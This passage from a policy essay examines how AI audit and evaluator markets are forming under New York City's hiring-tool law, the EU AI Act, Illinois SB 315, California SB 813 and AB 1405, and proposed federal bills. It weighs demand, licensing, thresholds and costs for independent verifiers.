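The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, including combinations such as Black women, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws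 against discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good employees.

The city published its final rules for the calculation in April 2023, about 16 months after the law was enacted. Enforcement began later, so auditors knew by then what to compute.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

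Companies that didn't comply with New York City's AI audit law faced little risk of being caught. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years.

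A small audit trade did form, made up of specialists such as BABL AI and consultants who already did statistical work for employers. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with people working under the law, found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor. One audit of a vendor's tool can also serve many of the vendor's customers, so if 1,000 employers use 20 tools between them, the market could be closer to 20 audits a year than to 1,000.

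Weak demand explains this result better than an unsettled method does, since the arithmetic was about as settled as an AI test gets. The law caused much of that weak demand by letting employers decide whether they were covered. By contrast, most of Gujarat's plants bought pollution audits, though the audits were bad.

### The EU lets most makers check themselves

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, but it does not require outside testing for most of them.

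| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometric systems, if the maker follows harmonised standards in full | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometric systems otherwise | A notified body |
| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

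For some biometric systems used by police or immigration services, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

Contrary to the usual argument about standards, the rules for biometric systems create more work for independent assessors while standards are missing. The maker of a face-recognition system has to hire a notified body until the harmonised standards exist, and can then follow them and check itself. An investor who set up a notified body for biometric AI therefore has little reason to want the standards soon. American assessors of driverless cars also faced the prospect of losing work when carmakers asked for a standard that would let them certify their own cars.

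The standards are late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. When it became clear that they wouldn't be ready for the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026, the EU amended the Act. The rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The Commission had first proposed to begin the countdown to the rules when it judged that enough standards and guidance were available, with those dates as the latest the rules could start. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which certifiers can plan around, as crash-test laboratories do with Euro NCAP's timetable.

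Even so, a certifier that qualified in time for August 2026 has already paid to do so and must now wait for much of the work. Designation has also been slow. Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline to set up the national authorities that assess and designate notified bodies. The EU had a similar problem with medical devices, where certifiers could not start work until they had permission.

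The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to frontier testing. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. A developer doesn't need independent evaluators for a model that is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

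The second exception is sensible for a young field, but it weakens the duty when evaluators are scarce, and the duty was supposed to end that shortage. A developer that would rather not be tested has no reason to help new evaluators qualify. If developers had to publish the results of public calls, investors could at least see how much work was going unfilled.

### Illinois orders an audit

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage in a single incident. The developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi,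 Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a body of rules that took decades to develop, and nothing equivalent exists for AI. Accountants have general standards for examining whether a company has complied with a law, but these cover how to gather evidence and word a conclusion, not how to judge the quality of a developer's test for biological weapons risk.

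Illinois mostly avoids the problem of unsettled methods by limiting what the audit report must cover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the required contents: whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, an assessment of its internal controls, and the auditor's methods and procedures for handling conflicts of interest. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. This gives auditors better access than most evaluators get under private contracts, although the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules.

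Trade groups opposed the audit requirement as premature. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that there were no certified auditors, audit methods or authoritative safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, endorsed the bill.

The Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will speed up the growth of expertise and standards, and that the audit is modest because it only compares a company with its own promises. The reply seems right about the number of auditors. If eight developers each needed a team of six, the whole market would need 48 people. That is more than METR's technical staff, but not impossible to find across several evaluators and accounting firms in 18 months. Illinois also has no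 approval queue like the one that delayed Europe's device certifiers, because auditors don't have to be licensed first.

The reply is weaker on audit quality. A developer writes the framework it will be audited against, so vague promises are safest. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find it had breached. A developer that promises 300 test runs and does 280 will look worse than one that promises no specific number and does 20. Without some minimum for what a framework must promise, the market could reward auditors for checking paperwork, as Gujarat's did. The Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

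The work may also go to accountants. Cooley, another law firm, compares the Illinois audit with the one the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. Big accounting firms did most of the first audits under the EU law. They could reassign existing staff, which is a good way to deal with an unsettled method but adds little testing capacity.

Skipping the audit is unlikely to appeal to developers, though the fines are small, at up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. If an audit cost $5m, a developer could save money by paying the first fine, but skipping the audit would embarrass a company that had publicly endorsed the law.

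### Models below the threshold

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500m in the previous year. California and New York use almost the same thresholds.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Legislators presumably thought they were covering the most capable models, but the 10^26 threshold misses some of them.

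Anthropic probably still has to buy an audit. "Most" leaves room for at least one model above the line, and one is enough to make it a frontier developer. But several duties, such as publishing a transparency report before release, apply to frontier models only. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose best public model was outside those duties. (California's law, on which Illinois based its own, also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, so a model just under the line might still cross it.)

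A new competitor that reached the frontier with 8 × 10^25 operations and never trained anything larger would need no audit, whatever its revenue. As training becomes more efficient, more companies could do this, and evaluators would lose customers even if the law stayed the same. A threshold that also counted measured capabilities would be less vulnerable to this problem, but it would require agreement on how to measure them.

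### California builds the profession first

California's legislators have tried repeatedly to require AI audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 1 July, legislators removed audit requirements from earlier versions of the state's frontier AI law and of bills on companion chatbots and healthcare. New York also dropped an audit clause from its own frontier law. An evaluator that hired staff because of any of these drafts would have been preparing for a requirement that was later removed.

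The same analysis quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The committee's analyst concluded that the main obstacle to audit mandates was the missing framework for auditors rather than a lack of interest. If so, legislators won't require audits until there are auditors, but few people will become auditors until audits are required. Some of the trade groups' members may also be citing these gaps because they don't want to be audited.

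On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws intended to break the circle from the supply side. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) differs a lot from the drafts that many commentators described. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The 2028 deadline applies to the requirements and procedures, not to the certification of verifiers as some reports say, so the first designations could come later.

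Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. The law says so explicitly.

The companion law, AB 1405, controls who may call themselves an auditor. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the final version. From 1 January 2029, only people and firms on a state register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which means one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors have to:

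- follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available";
- explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods;
- report gaps in the evidence or access they received;
- refuse to audit their own work;
- keep their staff from seeking or negotiating a job with the client during the audit.

The last rule would forbid the kind of job talks that Bak-Coleman found in an assessment of Anthropic. But a plain test of a model's dangerous abilities may not count as a covered audit, so an evaluator might do that work without registering.

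The words "to the extent appropriate standards are available" let a law require audits before a standard exists. Auditors can start with their own methods but must switch as standards appear. Because they pay for the switch, they have a reason to prefer general-purpose tools.

Registration could be expensive for small firms. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5m to $10m a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If auditors split $5m equally, each would pay $100,000 a year if there were 50 of them, or $10,000 if there were 500. The legislature could subsidise the fees. Licensed accountants have another advantage, because they can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's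 standards.

The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before creating a category of state-approved verifiers. It also feared that the state would favour particular methods too early, and complained that SB 813 requires no minimum experience or accreditation. These are fair points, but they are hard to satisfy together, because a state that demanded proven methods and long experience would approve almost nobody. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI, an Alliance member, called the two laws a step in the right direction.

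Under SB 813, when a company is sued for causing harm, the fact that it had an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. The Alliance objects that this could push companies to buy audits as a legal defense. Evaluators would probably welcome those purchases, since no other part of the law creates demand for their work.

### Licensing verifiers on outcomes

SB 813 reflects a broader idea about how to regulate before methods are settled. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, promotes a version of this approach.

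It might work as follows for customer-service chatbots:

1. The state sets an outcome, such as no more than one leak of personal data per million conversations.
2. Verifiers apply for licences and show why their methods should achieve it.
3. Each developer picks a licensed verifier, which tests the chatbot and keeps monitoring it.
4. The state collects data on actual leaks and withdraws the licence of a verifier whose clients do badly.

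This approach would appeal to investors because they wouldn't need to guess which method a committee will choose. A verifier with an unusual test could use it at once and replace it when models changed. Competition might also reveal which tests work, which regulators badly need to know. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in its letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they take effect.

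The state can judge verifiers by outcomes only if it can observe those outcomes. Leaks from chatbots are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the state will tolerate one serious incident per 1,000 model-years, and a verifier oversees 20 models for five years, or 100 model-years in all. A verifier that is ten times too lenient should expect one incident in that time, but it has about a 37% chance of seeing none. If none occurred, it would keep its licence and probably its reputation, and developers would like it because it was cheap. For dangerous abilities, the state would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods.

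Developers would also seek out lenient verifiers, as Lerner and Tirole's model of certification suggests. Measured outcomes limit this for common harms, but very little limits it for rare ones.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves earlier drafts of the California bill. In one, the attorney general would have designated private bodies that presented a plan for keeping risk acceptable. A developer whose model one of these bodies had certified would have been presumed, unless shown otherwise, to have taken reasonable care. That presumption could have been worth a lot to developers. For example, a developer that expected to lose $10m in lawsuits would pay up to $2m for certification that cut this loss by a fifth. A later draft replaced the presumption with a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards, and amendments on 24 August removed the commission too. The enacted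 law still lets applicants propose their own methods, but the state sets no outcome and no company has to take part.

### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 is at an earlier stage, and verifiers cannot yet apply for a license. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the bill directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verifiers and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, thinks Virginia could be a good place for start-ups because so many technology firms there already work for the federal government.

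Congress could move ahead of all the states with the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The bill would set uniform national rules for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. In September OpenAI backed parts of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

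Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill is drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The proposal's June draft had the most detailed plan for licensing. The federal AI centre, CAISI, would license verifiers, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and suspend those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to judge both whether their safety practices were adequate and whether they had followed them. This would be much harder than Illinois's audit and would require far more testing capacity.

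In June, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. It also proposed that the government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help fund new ones. By October it was circulating a draft bill that would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

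| Measure | Must developers buy an audit? | Does the auditor need approval? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | No, but it must be competent and independent | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Only to use the state's designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes, registration for covered audits | From January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Under study | Possible bill in 2027 |
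| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year | Yes, a federal licence | Not enacted |

Provisional licences for evaluators, with a fixed expiry date, would be a reasonable compromise. There is a decent case against licensing now, because a licence would fix one view of competence before the field has settled on one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still describes assessment as "an open technical and policy challenge". Licensing would also keep out small evaluators while they waited for approval, as happened to MET, the Baltimore electrical laboratory. But if nobody licenses evaluators, the decision about who is qualified falls to the developer, who has a reason to choose badly.

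The possible federal override matters more to investors than the licence. A federal law with its own audit requirement would probably preserve most of what an evaluator had built for Illinois, but one that overrode state laws without such a requirement would eliminate the mandate, much as the Pentagon's suspension did for cybersecurity assessors. Illinois has tried to protect its audit by accepting compliance with a federal standard only if that standard includes a matching audit requirement, according to Wilson Sonsini, but Congress could still override the state's law.

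### Are evaluators hiring?

There is little public evidence yet that evaluators are hiring or buying equipment because of these laws. The growth at METR and the venture money for red-teaming firms have other explanations, and much of the money came before Illinois acted. Some firms have tried to shape the rules, as the audit firm Eticas did by supporting SB 813, but a letter of support requires almost no investment.

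Lawyers have given the clearest response so far. Cooley advertises its experience with new audit regimes and tells developers to start preparing well before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Lawyers have an interest in giving this advice to developers, who are the customers for audits, but evaluators would also benefit if developers took it.

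It is early to expect much more. If the theory of waiting is right, investment comes late, as it did in cybersecurity, where assessors joined fastest once the Pentagon's rules were in force. The Illinois market is also small. If eight developers each paid $3m a year, evaluators would earn $24m a year, about a third of what METR raised from donors in six months. That could support a few specialised teams but not an industry. New York City's law had far more potential customers but produced little work because most employers could avoid the audit, which the few developers covered by the Illinois law can't easily do.

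Some costs could be higher than a new auditor expects. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. An annual compliance audit should need less computing, but an auditor that wanted to check a developer's test results itself would still need some. It would have to charge for that computing or accept it free from the company it was auditing.

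Trial audits may be the best early indicator of investment. A six-person team costs perhaps $3m a year, and an evaluator that hires one at the start of 2027 has to pay it for 12 months before Illinois requires anyone to buy an audit. The fee for a trial audit in 2027 would cover part of the team's salaries, and the developer and evaluator would learn which parts of the framework an auditor can check.
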